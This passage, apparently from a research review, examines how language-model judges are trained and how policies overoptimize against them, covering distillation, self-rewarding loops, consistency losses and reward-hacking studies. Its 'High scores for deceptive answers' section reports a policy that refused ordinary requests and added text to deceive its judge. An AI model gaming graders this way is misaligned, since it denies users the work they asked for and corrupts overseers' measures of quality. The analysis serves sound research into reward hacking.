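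The first stage is distillation. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet saw pairs with known labels and wrote arguments for the labelled answer, and the judge learned to reproduce about 8,700 of these arguments. Chen and colleagues then used GRPO on the remaining labels, because they expected a distilled judge to overfit to patterns in its training data. They compared four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, using RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, a benchmark for judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness:

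| Training | Pairs used | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | All | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Distilled reasoning | About 9,000 | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |
| Distilled reasoning, then verdicts only | All | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| Distilled reasoning, then reinforcement learning | All | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

Supervised training on the remaining verdicts raised the distilled judge's RewardBench score by 2.2 points but lowered its RMB score by 6.6, which looks like overfitting. Reinforcement learning on the same labels raised all three scores. But the judge trained only on verdicts stopped writing out its reasoning, so the two judges differed in both training method and whether they wrote out reasoning. The claim that distilled reasoning itself overfits has less support, because the distilled judge had seen far fewer pairs than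 the final one. A fairer test would distil reasoning for every pair.

Distillation matters less than the paper's conclusion suggests. On RewardBench, the original Qwen model scored 85.8. Reinforcement learning without distillation raised this to 89.5, and the prompt that asks for rubrics and classification raised it to 90.8. Distilling first added only 0.6 more. Chen and colleagues nevertheless call reinforcement learning alone insufficient. Their stronger evidence is that a 14-billion-parameter model's reward rose smoothly when training started with distillation but dropped sharply near the end without it.

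They also compare how the two kinds of judge assessed a pair of answers listing symptoms of sickle cell disease. The judge without distillation favoured the answer with the longer, tidier list. RM-R1 gave accuracy 40% of the weight and correctly chose the other answer, objecting that the longer list included items that aren't typical of the disease, such as vision loss. That objection is doubtful, because sickle cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss. The reward depends only on the verdict, so a correct verdict with a doubtful reason still receives the full reward.

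### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Faulty reasoning often reaches the right verdict on a pair because there are only two options, whereas it rarely reaches the right answer to a mathematics problem, which has many possible answers. Suppose a judge finds the decisive flaw on 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It is right on 80% of pairs, and a quarter of those right verdicts are lucky guesses. Guesses mostly add noise to training, since the wrong ones lose about as much reward as the right ones gain. A bad reason that often points to the right answer does more harm. If the better answer is longer in 65% of the training pairs, a judge that picks the longer answer as "more comprehensive" is rewarded more often than not, so it learns to give that reason.

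Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often judges reach correct verdicts with flawed critiques. They used HelpSteer3, a preference collection in which people also wrote comments on the answers, and counted a judge's critique as flawed if it missed the human's main points. Critiques were flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. Some of these critiques may have been sound but different from the human's. Gemini also compared the judges' critiques, including its own, with the human comments.

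The human comments made that comparison much more reliable. The researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or not, then tested how well language models could reproduce the labels. GPT-5 mini matched 49% of the labels when asked directly whether a critique was correct, and 86% when it compared the critique's main points with a human's. For Gemini, the figures were 73% and 92%.

Wang and colleagues then turned this comparison into a reward. GPT-5 mini extracts the main points from both texts and computes the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the judge's points that the human also made) with recall (the share of the human's points that the judge found):

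F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If the human made two points and the judge made three, including both of the human's, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. If the judge found only one of the human's points, F1 drops to 0.4. The complete reward is

- −1 for an invalid format
- 0 for a wrong verdict
- 1 for a right verdict
- 1 + λ for a right verdict with an F1 above 0.5, where λ sets the size of the bonus.

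Using recall alone encouraged reward hacking, since a judge can raise its recall by listing as many complaints as it can. Giving the bonus to good critiques that came with wrong verdicts also lowered accuracy.

Most preference data has labels but no comments. To extend the bonus to such data, the researchers trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the request, the two answers and the judge's critique. They kept updating MetaRM on the commented pairs during training, because a fixed version became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed. Giving the bonus only to commented pairs worked worse than giving no bonus at all, and the researchers attribute this to conflicting rewards.

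The human comments improved the 7-billion-parameter judge's scores on all seven tests, but the average gain was smaller than the paper reports. The paper gives the judge an overall score of 64.8%, but the seven results average 63.4%. The same training without the bonus averaged 61.6%, so the human comments added 1.9 points rather than 3.2. The judge also used "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

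The difference was larger when the judges supplied the reward for training a policy. After 100 steps, language models compared the two policies on Arena-Hard, and the one trained with the bonus judge won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%. Its answers were shorter, so length doesn't explain the result. The margin ranged from 23.3 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the evaluator to 5.5 with Qwen3 Max. When the judges instead picked one of eight programs, the bonus judge raised the share of problems solved from 77% to 86%, while the judge trained on verdicts alone lowered it to 75%. Training the judge with the bonus took 26% more time per step, provided the critiques could be scored while the judge was still generating others.

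When a developer can run the result, the evidence for a critique can come from a machine instead of a person. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), a critic reads a web page's requirements and code without seeing how the page behaves in a browser. It is first rewarded for correctly diagnosing which requirements the page meets, and later also for advice that leads to a better page, so a lucky diagnosis with useless advice receives less reward.

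### Updating a judge from expert comments

Comments can also keep a judge accurate while a policy trains against it. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) train a policy on a cheap proxy judge's scores until an expert's scores for the policy's answers stop rising or a fixed number of steps has passed. The expert then comments on a sample of the policy's latest answers, the proxy learns from the comments, and training resumes.

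In the tests, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment research. For both tasks, the proxy was built from the same model as the policy. The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that each method achieved, where 100% is the improvement from having the expert score every answer. Using the expert for every answer took up to roughly 100,000 judgments and raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans.

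| Method | Stories: improvement achieved | Stories: expert judgments | Plans: improvement achieved | Plans: expert judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy with no expert comments | 8% | Only to decide when to stop | 39% | Only to decide when to stop |
| Comments turned into a rubric in the proxy's prompt | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer | About 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on comments, small budget | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
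| Fine-tuning on comments, large budget | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | Not given |

Changing the prompt was much less effective than fine-tuning. For plans, the rubrics did no better than the proxy's original prompt, and for stories, rewriting the rubric after the first update helped little further. Most of the expert judgments in the prompting experiments were used to choose between prompts and to check whether the policy had begun to exploit the proxy.

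The expert's comments mattered more than its scores. A proxy that learned only to predict the expert's scores failed within 200 steps after every update, even with the largest budget. This proxy also lacked written reasoning, which may partly explain the failure. Another version of the proxy graded answers while seeing the expert's comments, then learned to write the same judgments without them. It did just as well when the comments came without a score, which is useful if human experts find it easier to explain a weakness than to score it.

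Ye and Benton also derive a rough test for whether a proxy will help. To a first approximation, one training step changes the expert's average score by

η · E[R_expert · A_proxy]

where η is the step size, R_expert is the expert's score and A_proxy is the proxy's advantage for the same answer. The expert's score should rise if the answers that the proxy favours for each prompt are also the ones the expert scores higher. In practice, better agreement usually predicted better training, but the expert's score sometimes fell even while the agreement was positive.

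The main limitation is that the "expert" was another language model, Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for plans. The experiment therefore simulates outside evidence by copying a stronger model. The same model also measured the improvement, so copying its consistent errors would count as success. Human experts may also be less consistent than a model. The experiment covered only two tasks, with one or two runs per method. Even with the savings, the smallest fine-tuning budget began with 3,000 expert judgments, which would take people 1,500 hours at half an hour each.

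### Refreshing a self-judge with checkable tasks

A developer can also combine self-judging with outside evidence. According to its announcement, Kimi K2, a large open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, acts as its own critic on tasks without checkable answers, such as research reports. It scores its answers against rubrics, and those scores serve as rewards. The critic keeps training on the model's latest attempts at tasks with checkable answers.

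Nain's *Kimi K2*, a summary of the model's technical report, adds that the critic started with supervised training on public and in-house preference data. The critic then compares answers in pairs, using rubrics that include some written by people. The critic therefore gets outside evidence from the original preference data, the human-written rubrics and the checkable tasks.

The arrangement corrects a critic that misjudges a mathematics answer, which solves one problem of the pure self-rewarding loop. That correction improves the critic's judgment of research reports only if the skill carries over. K2's benchmark results reflect its entire training, so they don't show how much the refreshed critic contributed.

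Liu and colleagues' work on DeepSeek-GRM tests more directly whether judging skill carries over from one field to another. When they removed all data based on a collection of mathematics problems, the judge's accuracy on hard chat fell from 78.3% to 70.4%, although hard chat has little to do with mathematics. Accuracy on ordinary chat rose slightly, from 94.1% to 96.1%. Checkable evidence from one field can thus improve judgments in another, though Su and colleagues' results on interference show that it can also harm them.

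### The scarcity of outside evidence

Defenders of the other three views can reply that outside evidence is scarcest where developers most need a judge. If a program can check an answer, it can usually supply the reward directly. When DeepSeek-GRM was trained on single answers, with no other answer for comparison, the training used only questions that a program could check. Putting the correct answer in the judge's prompt raised its accuracy on checkable questions from 59.8% to 91.6%, but a developer who already has the correct answer has much less need of a judge.

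For essays, advice and research plans, the evidence has to come from people, who are slow and often disagree. Yuan and colleagues proposed self-rewarding partly because human judgment is limited. A teacher model, or a model judging itself, can grade any number of answers on any subject, and its rewards, even if imperfect, may be more useful than none.

The scarcity is less of a problem if a judge can learn from a small amount of evidence. MetaRM extended comments from one collection to others that had none, and the expert in Ye and Benton's experiments commented on only a small fraction of the answers. But Ye and Benton deliberately studied tasks that experts can judge well but don't have time to judge often. Where experts can't reliably tell a good answer from a bad one, the judge may learn their mistakes from their comments, just as it would learn a teacher model's mistakes from its verdicts.

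## Does training on its own judgments make a model a better judge?

Defenders of self-rewarding expect a model's judging to improve along with its answers, because grading is itself an instruction to follow, and better grades should then produce better training data. Critics expect the loop to repeat the model's errors. If a model wrongly prefers long answers, training makes its answers longer, and the next round provides no signal to correct the mistake. The original experiment did not show which view is right, since most of its judge's improvement came before the self-rewarding rounds.

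### Two rewards from the same model

After a round of self-rewarding, a model can rank its answers by its written verdicts or by its implicit reward. DPO trains the implicit reward to fit the verdicts, so the two rankings should match. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*.

They started with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and fine-tuned it on about 6,000 ordinary instructions and 2,000 judging examples. For the judging examples, Llama 3 70B Instruct graded pairs from Open Assistant's human preference data, so this loop also began with outside help. In each of three rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 4,000 prompts and graded them with the original five-point prompt. The table gives the share of pairs on which the written verdict and the implicit reward disagreed.

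| Round | Pairs from the previous round | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 48.6% | 50.3% |
| 3 | 48.3% | 52.5% |

Two unrelated labellers who each pick the first answer half the time will disagree on half of all pairs, so the model's written verdict gave almost no information about its implicit reward. The disagreement rate can't show which of the two was wrong, because a judge that guesses at random also disagrees with a perfect judge half the time. But on RewardBench, when the self-rewarding model gave the two answers in a pair different grades, its written verdicts were right only about 50% of the time, while its implicit reward did better. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, a version that Mistral trained to follow instructions, the written verdicts reached about 60%.

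The disagreement on the previous round's pairs is more surprising, because the model had just trained on them. Zhou and colleagues argue that the implicit reward should still match the labels used in that training, so the judge's verdicts must have changed since it assigned them. The new verdicts might be better than the old ones, or both might be unreliable. Accuracy at chance level favours the second explanation. The loop pairs the highest- and lowest-graded of four answers. If the grades are mostly noise, regrading a pair will reverse its order about half the time.

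### Longer answers

The same loop seemed to work well on Mistral-7B-Instruct, at least by the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 16.1% | 26.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 23.5% | 26.7% | 24.8% | 24.0% |
| Average answer length | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |

The raw win rate rose by 12.3 points and the length-controlled rate by only 0.5, while the answers grew 85% longer. After the first round, the length-controlled rate fell while the raw rate kept rising. The pattern was similar for the weaker Mistral-7B, whose length-controlled rate rose from 10.7% to 12.6% and then fell back to 10.7%. These results cast some doubt on the original experiment's win rates, which were not corrected for length.

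These results don't prove that self-judging is useless. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the ordinary loop raised the length-controlled win rate considerably with the help of a rule favouring shorter answers, so the lack of such a rule may explain some of the failure on Mistral. But the meta-judge experiment showed that a better policy doesn't imply a better judge.

### Training the two rewards to agree

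Zhou and colleagues' remedy, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), adds a loss that pulls the two rewards together. The judge now compares two answers directly. Let P be the probability that the implicit reward prefers the first answer, and Q the probability that the written verdict does, averaged over two judging prompts and both orders of the answers. If the implicit reward gives either answer more than 70%, the loss for the verdict is

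KL(Q ‖ P) + H(Q)

where H(Q) is the entropy of the verdict, which is highest when Q is 50%. Training treats P as fixed while it adjusts Q. A second term does the same with the roles exchanged, which makes the loss symmetric. Without the entropy terms, the two rewards could agree by both settling at 50%.

The formula simplifies to −Q · log P − (1 − Q) · log(1 − P). If P is 0.8, the loss is 0.78 at Q = 0.6, 0.50 at Q = 0.8 and 0.22 at Q = 1. Training therefore pushes the verdict past the implicit reward's 80% towards certainty, whether or not the favoured answer is better. Sharpening similarly makes a model's most likely answer more likely.

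SCIR also limits DPO to pairs on which the two rewards agree, and the model being trained relabels the pairs at every step. In the later rounds, SCIR subtracts a penalty from the judge's preference for longer answers. The next table compares four sources of labels for Mistral-7B, each over three rounds.

| Source of labels | Length-controlled win rate, start | After round 3 | Answer length, start | After round 3 |
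|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written verdict | 10.7% | 10.7% | 965 | 1,192 |
| Implicit reward | 10.7% | 14.2% | 952 | 1,390 |
| External reward model | 10.2% | 15.9% | 945 | 1,291 |
| SCIR | 10.8% | 24.9% | 953 | 1,941 |

On Mistral-7B-Instruct, SCIR raised the length-controlled win rate from 22.1% to 35.0%, with almost all of the gain in the first two rounds. It even beat the external reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model trained on outside preference data. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the external model suffered from distribution shift because it hadn't been trained on Mistral's own answers.

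This is a large gain, but answer length doubled here too. The length-controlled rate adjusts for this statistically, but may not fully correct for it. The MT-Bench score, which rose from 5.39 to 6.18, has no such correction. SCIR also differed from the written-verdict loop in several ways besides consistency, including pairwise judging, more prompts and the length penalty. One of its two judging prompts was the one AlpacaEval uses to choose a winner, so the model was trained with the test's own judging instructions.

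The ablations only partly separate these factors. Zhou and colleagues started from the SCIR model that had reached 18.5% after round 2 and repeated the third round, leaving out one component each time.

| Third round | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Full SCIR | 24.9% |
| Without the consistency loss | 22.7% |
| Without DPO on agreed pairs | 22.4% |
| Without multiple judging prompts | 23.8% |
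| Without the length penalty | 23.4% |
| Without the adaptive reference model | 23.6% |

The adaptive reference model is a rule for choosing between the original model and the latest one as DPO's baseline. Removing any single component reduced that round's 6.4-point gain by at most 2.5 points. Every version began with a model that had already trained for two rounds with all the components, so the experiment can't show how the loop would have done without one of them from the start.

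### Whether agreement shows correctness

Agreement between two judges is useful evidence when they make different mistakes. Suppose each is right on 70% of pairs and their errors are independent. They then agree on 58% of pairs and are right on 84% of those. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every pair but are still right on only 70%.

The written verdict and the implicit reward come from the same weights, so they probably share some errors. SCIR's loss also trains them to agree, which makes their later agreement weaker evidence that either is correct. For example, a model that always preferred the longer answer by both measures would be perfectly consistent, even when the longer answer was worse.

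Zhou and colleagues do have outside evidence that agreement helps. On RewardBench, the labels the two rewards agreed on were more accurate than the labels from either reward alone. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, SCIR's agreed labels became more accurate from round to round, while the ordinary loop's agreed labels became less accurate. However, each method's accuracy covers only the pairs for which it produced a usable label, and the pairs on which the rewards agree may be easier to judge.

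### Agreement between rounds

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) measures agreement between successive versions of a model. It uses the implicit reward as the judge, because written verdicts from models of about 7 billion parameters lowered performance in the first round. The current and previous versions each rank the same five answers to a prompt. The consistency rate C is the share of answer pairs that both versions put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. If the versions agree on eight of the ten pairs for every prompt, C is 0.8.

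The loss then mixes the preferred order with its reverse:

C · L(chosen over rejected) + (1 − C) · L(rejected over chosen)

where L is the ordinary DPO loss. With C at 0.8, the loss is lowest when the model's implicit reward gives the chosen answer an 80% chance of being preferred. Ordinary DPO would keep pushing this towards 100%. The method is meant to stop a model from learning a strong preference between two answers of similar quality. But because C is an average, a clear pair and a doubtful one get the same softened label.

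Wang and colleagues measured Llama 3's average accuracy on five sets of science, common-sense and mathematics questions. The ordinary loop also used the implicit reward.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 68.6% |
| *CREAM* | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 83.1% | 82.7% |

The ordinary loop's accuracy rose less than a point before declining, and it ended 11.6 points below its starting level. This supports the critics and suggests that three-round experiments may stop too early to catch the damage. *CREAM* prevented the collapse, although its accuracy also stopped rising after the third round. With a fixed consistency rate chosen by hand, accuracy reached only 81.3% in round 2, so measuring the rate seems to help.

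The weaker Llama 2 started at 49.4% accuracy. Two rounds of the ordinary loop lowered this to 40.1%, while *CREAM* reached 50.5%, so consistency mostly prevented harm for this model. An external reward model, with help from the correct answers to the training questions, raised accuracy by 10 points to 59.4%.

*CREAM* also shows that successive versions of a model can agree with each other much more often than they are right. After the second round, the new version ranked 92% of answer pairs in the same order as the previous one, but the method's accuracy at picking the better answer never passed 70%, either on RewardBench or on a test set built from the model's own answers.

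### When a model's checking adds anything

Self-judging can improve a model only if its verdicts separate its better answers from its worse ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap:

gap = J(answers after filtering) − J(all answers)

where J is the average quality of a set of answers, and the filter keeps those the model itself rates highly. If 40% of a model's answers are correct and 50% of those it keeps are correct, the gap is 10 points. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, so they also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement. In the example, with one prompt, this is 10/60, or about 17%.

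They sampled 128 answers to each question from pretrained models in several families, with up to 72 billion parameters. The gap was close to zero in four situations:

- **Factual questions.** Qwen2 72B answered 41.5% of a set of trivia questions correctly, but filtering changed this by less than half a point. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognize it either.
- **Small models.** On mathematics problems, Llama 2 7B and models with half a billion parameters gained nothing from nearly every method of checking.
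- **Unfamiliar reasoning.** Checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one, but most models couldn't use this advantage even on a four-by-four grid. Qwen2 7B had no gap. Qwen2 72B solved 8.8%, and filtering raised this by 17.0 points.
- **Later rounds.** When Qwen1.5 models trained repeatedly on their own filtered answers to grade-school mathematics problems, the gap almost disappeared within two or three rounds.

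Llama 2 7B is also the model on which the ordinary loop did so badly in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The case for self-rewarding is stronger with larger models. When the model reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining. Zhou's and Wang's teams tested only models of about 7 billion parameters, so the failures they found may not carry over to a model ten times as large. But the gains still ran out in larger models. In Song and colleagues' repeated training, the gap closed at a similar rate in models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

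The gap can vanish even if the judge hasn't become worse, because filtering removes the errors a model can detect and leaves the ones it misses. Song and colleagues found a related effect when they used one model to check another's answers. The same checker produced a smaller gain when the answers came from a stronger model, because their errors were harder to spot. They also found that repeated training raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer in a small number of samples but lowered it in a large number. The models may have been discarding rare correct answers and settling on common wrong ones.

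Measuring the gap before training also helps identify misleading gains. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved more in their first round than the gap could explain, because they also learned to put the answer in the format the test required.

Song and colleagues' results give some support to combining several judgments from one model. On grade-school mathematics, the best single checking method for Qwen2 72B produced a gap of 2.5 points, while keeping only answers that passed all three methods produced a gap of 3.7 points. Nobody had trained these methods to agree, and their scores were only weakly correlated.

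### Solving a problem but misjudging the answers

The defenders' argument assumes that a model will use its growing ability when it judges. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, found that models often fail to do this. Models that solve more problems tend to be better judges on average. But on individual problems that a model had solved, it still chose the wrong one of two answers in 14.9 to 35.2% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 50% for random guessing.

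In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly found that f(8) = 2, so the coordinates add up to 10. As a judge, it then praised an answer that gave 4 and criticized the one that gave 10.

Ordinary inconsistency may explain part of this gap. A model that solves a problem on half its attempts will sometimes succeed when answering and fail when judging, even if it has no particular weakness as a judge. Sun and colleagues found that judges reached about 95% accuracy when the prompt contained the correct answer, so most of their errors seem to come from lacking a correct solution while judging.

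S2J (short for "Solve-to-Judge") makes the judge write its own solution before comparing the two answers. Reinforcement learning then gives half a point for a correct solution and half a point for a correct verdict. On open-ended tasks such as creative writing, a separate reward model scores the solution. The solution gets its half-point if its score is closer to the better answer's than to the worse one's, provided the reward model has ranked those two answers correctly.

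The table shows the effect of each reward on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first column is the share of solved problems that the model misjudged, and the second is its accuracy on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Training reward | Solved but misjudged | Judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 56.7% |
| Correct solution only | 44.5% | 53.4% |
| Correct verdict only | 30.4% | 62.5% |
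| Both | 21.1% | 65.5% |

Rewarding only correct solutions made the model a worse judge. The solving reward helped only when combined with a reward for correct verdicts. This is some evidence against the view that a model automatically gets better at judging as it gets better at answering, although the experiment covers only one small model and a reward that ignored the verdict.

Sun and colleagues call their training "self-evolving" because the judge doesn't copy a stronger model's judgments. However, the labels for its 20,000 training pairs came from known answers and human annotators, and the separate reward model supplied further evidence. The improvement therefore shows that a model can learn to use its own knowledge when judging, given outside labels that identify its wrong verdicts.

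## Does a judge that agrees with its teacher give a good training reward?

A developer who copies a stronger judge usually tests the copy by measuring how often it matches the teacher on a fixed set of answers. This static accuracy is easy to measure, but it covers only answers collected before the policy's training began. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards the answers the judge scores highest, including those it overrates.

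*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge's bias is the undeserved credit it gives for features such as length, flattery or a confident tone. Reward hacking is then a rise in the average bias during training. A judge can show almost no bias on a test set but a lot in training if the answers that trigger the bias are rare at first and become more common as training goes on.

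Suppose a judge scores everything correctly, except that it wrongly adds 2 points to answers with one particular flaw, which appears in 1 of every 1,000 answers from the untrained policy. A test set of 738 answers has a 48% chance of containing no example of the flaw. If all answers would otherwise score the same, the best policy under the usual KL-penalized objective with β = 0.2 multiplies the odds of the flaw by e^10, or about 22,000. The flaw then appears in 96% of the policy's answers, although the judge's accuracy on the test set has not changed. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested planted flaws with a small policy on mathematics problems, and found that which flaw the policy exploited first depended on how often the policy produced it as well as how often the judge accepted it.

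### The rise and fall of true quality

The standard way to study this problem comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings of every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality. This gold-standard model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, called proxies, learned from 90,000 of the labels. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold-standard model.

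The true score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. The researchers measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. When they sampled *n* answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest, the gain in true score followed

d · (a − b·d), with d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

and in reinforcement learning it followed

d · (a − b · log d)

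where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. Take a = 1 and b = 0.25 as an example. Choosing the best of about 150 answers gives the highest true gain, 1.0, while choosing the best of 60,000 gives only 0.66. The extra search mostly finds answers that the proxy overrates. Gao and colleagues settled on the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

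Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. A test set drawn from the same data would not reveal this error. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If true quality and the proxy's noise vary equally, an answer that the proxy scores 2 points above average is typically 1 point better than average, so noise halves the gain in this case but doesn't reverse it.

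Larger proxies and more training data led to higher true scores, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same error on held-out data would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and training data. They found only weak evidence for this, but if it were true, static accuracy would be a good guide to training.

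The gold-standard model in these experiments could itself be wrong, so a drop in its score might only reflect a disagreement between two fallible models. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring true reward with a program that checks every answer exactly. It trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against deliberately weakened checkers. With one of them, the policy ended up with a lower true reward than a policy trained on the exact reward. This happened in every replication run, and the difference was statistically significant in most.

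### Similar agreement, different results

Liu and colleagues, in their study of reasoning judges, applied Gao and colleagues' design to judges that write text. The teacher and gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which graded about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. The students were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Non-reasoning students learned to predict only the grade. Reasoning students, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to reproduce the teacher's written reasoning along with its grade. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

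r = (81 − (ŝ − s)²) / 81

where *s* is the teacher's grade, ŝ is the student's, and 81 is the largest possible squared error. If the teacher gives 7 and the student gives 4, the reward is 72/81, or 0.89. An error of one point earns 0.99.

Fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge's agreement with the teacher from 41.7 to 87.8 on 738 test answers. These scores are Krippendorff's alpha (100 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). The reasoning judges reached 85.9 with 4 billion parameters and 89.3 with 8 billion. Someone choosing a judge by this test would have little reason to prefer either kind, and might well choose the non-reasoning judge because it takes less compute to run.

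The two kinds of judge behaved very differently in training. Liu and colleagues used them to train policies based on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, and the teacher graded the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, but by the end every policy showed severe reward hacking and got low scores from the teacher. With larger judges, the teacher's scores peaked higher and declined later, but no judge prevented the decline.

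With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the teacher's scores kept rising along with the student's. Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge lost some of their gains as training went on, though less than policies trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

### High scores for deceptive answers

The teacher's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly. When Liu and colleagues read answers from the Llama policy after 1,100 steps, they found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests and then add text to deceive the judge into accepting the refusal as correct. It did this consistently across the roughly 100 answers they inspected. The teacher, which served as the gold standard, accepted these answers too, so its scores had failed as a measure of quality.

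The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard, where the judge is GPT-4.1. In creative writing, it beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time. That put the 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On the benchmark's hard prompts, it scored 39.1%. The policies built on the two Qwen models didn't do as well on Arena-Hard, so the evidence that the deception works on another judge comes from a single base model.

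The reasoning judges gave a better reward if the goal was a high score from gpt-oss-120b, but a user who asks for an essay and gets a refusal is worse off than before training. The usual sign of reward hacking is a rising score from the training judge and a falling score from a more trusted one. Here both scores rose, and the problem became clear only when people read the answers.

Liu and colleagues don't report how good the answers were before the rapid rise. The policies may have improved during the first several hundred steps, in which case stopping early would have produced a useful model, but we can't tell from the teacher's scores alone.

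### What the reasoning judges needed

Liu and colleagues then varied the judges' training to find out which parts mattered. The results show again how little static agreement predicted.

| Judge | What it learned from the teacher | Agreement | Effect on the policies' teacher scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | Grades | 87.8 | Severe reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | Grades, plus a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
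| 4B, reasoning | Long reasoning and grades | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning | Long reasoning and grades | 89.3 | High scores |
| 4B, reasoning | Grades only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning | Grades only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning | Medium reasoning and grades | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning, lower than with long |
| 8B, reasoning | Short reasoning and grades | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking than with medium reasoning |

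The judge with the highest agreement in the table, 89.7, led to reward hacking, while the 4-billion-parameter judge, at 85.9, did not. Three judges had agreement between 85.9 and 86.0, but one led to high teacher scores, one to reward hacking and one to a result in between.

Two of the judges wrote their own reasoning but had learned only from the teacher's grades, through reinforcement learning. Both led to reward hacking, so reasoning before grading was not enough, and the judge also had to learn how the teacher reasons. Rubrics written by the teacher didn't replace that training, although they raised the untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the teacher from 41.7 to 60.9. An untrained 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge led to only small gains, even though the scores it gave rose quickly.

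Longer reasoning also helped. Reasoning in the short, medium and long versions averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers trained the short and medium versions only on examples where the teacher gave the same grade as it did with long reasoning. The short version had about 125,000 training examples, compared with 164,000 for the long one, which may explain a small part of its weakness.

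The same pattern appeared when the judges compared pairs of answers. Each answer's reward was the share of the other seven sampled answers it beat. The non-reasoning judge matched the teacher's choice on 90.0% of test pairs and the reasoning judge on 94.8%. The policy trained with the non-reasoning judge showed severe reward hacking. The policy trained with the reasoning judge got high scores from the teacher and reached 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing and 86.2% on its hard prompts, but it too relied on deceptive answers. Pairwise training took about six times as long, so Liu and colleagues tested it with only one base policy.

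Liu and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that a judge gives rewards closer to its teacher's, even on unusual answers, when it has learned the teacher's reasoning. Their conclusion that supervising the reasoning process can be critical for a judge is broader than this evidence. Matching the teacher closely helps as long as the teacher's scores reflect quality, but once the policy learns to produce answers that the teacher overrates, the judge rewards them too.

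### When agreement is informative

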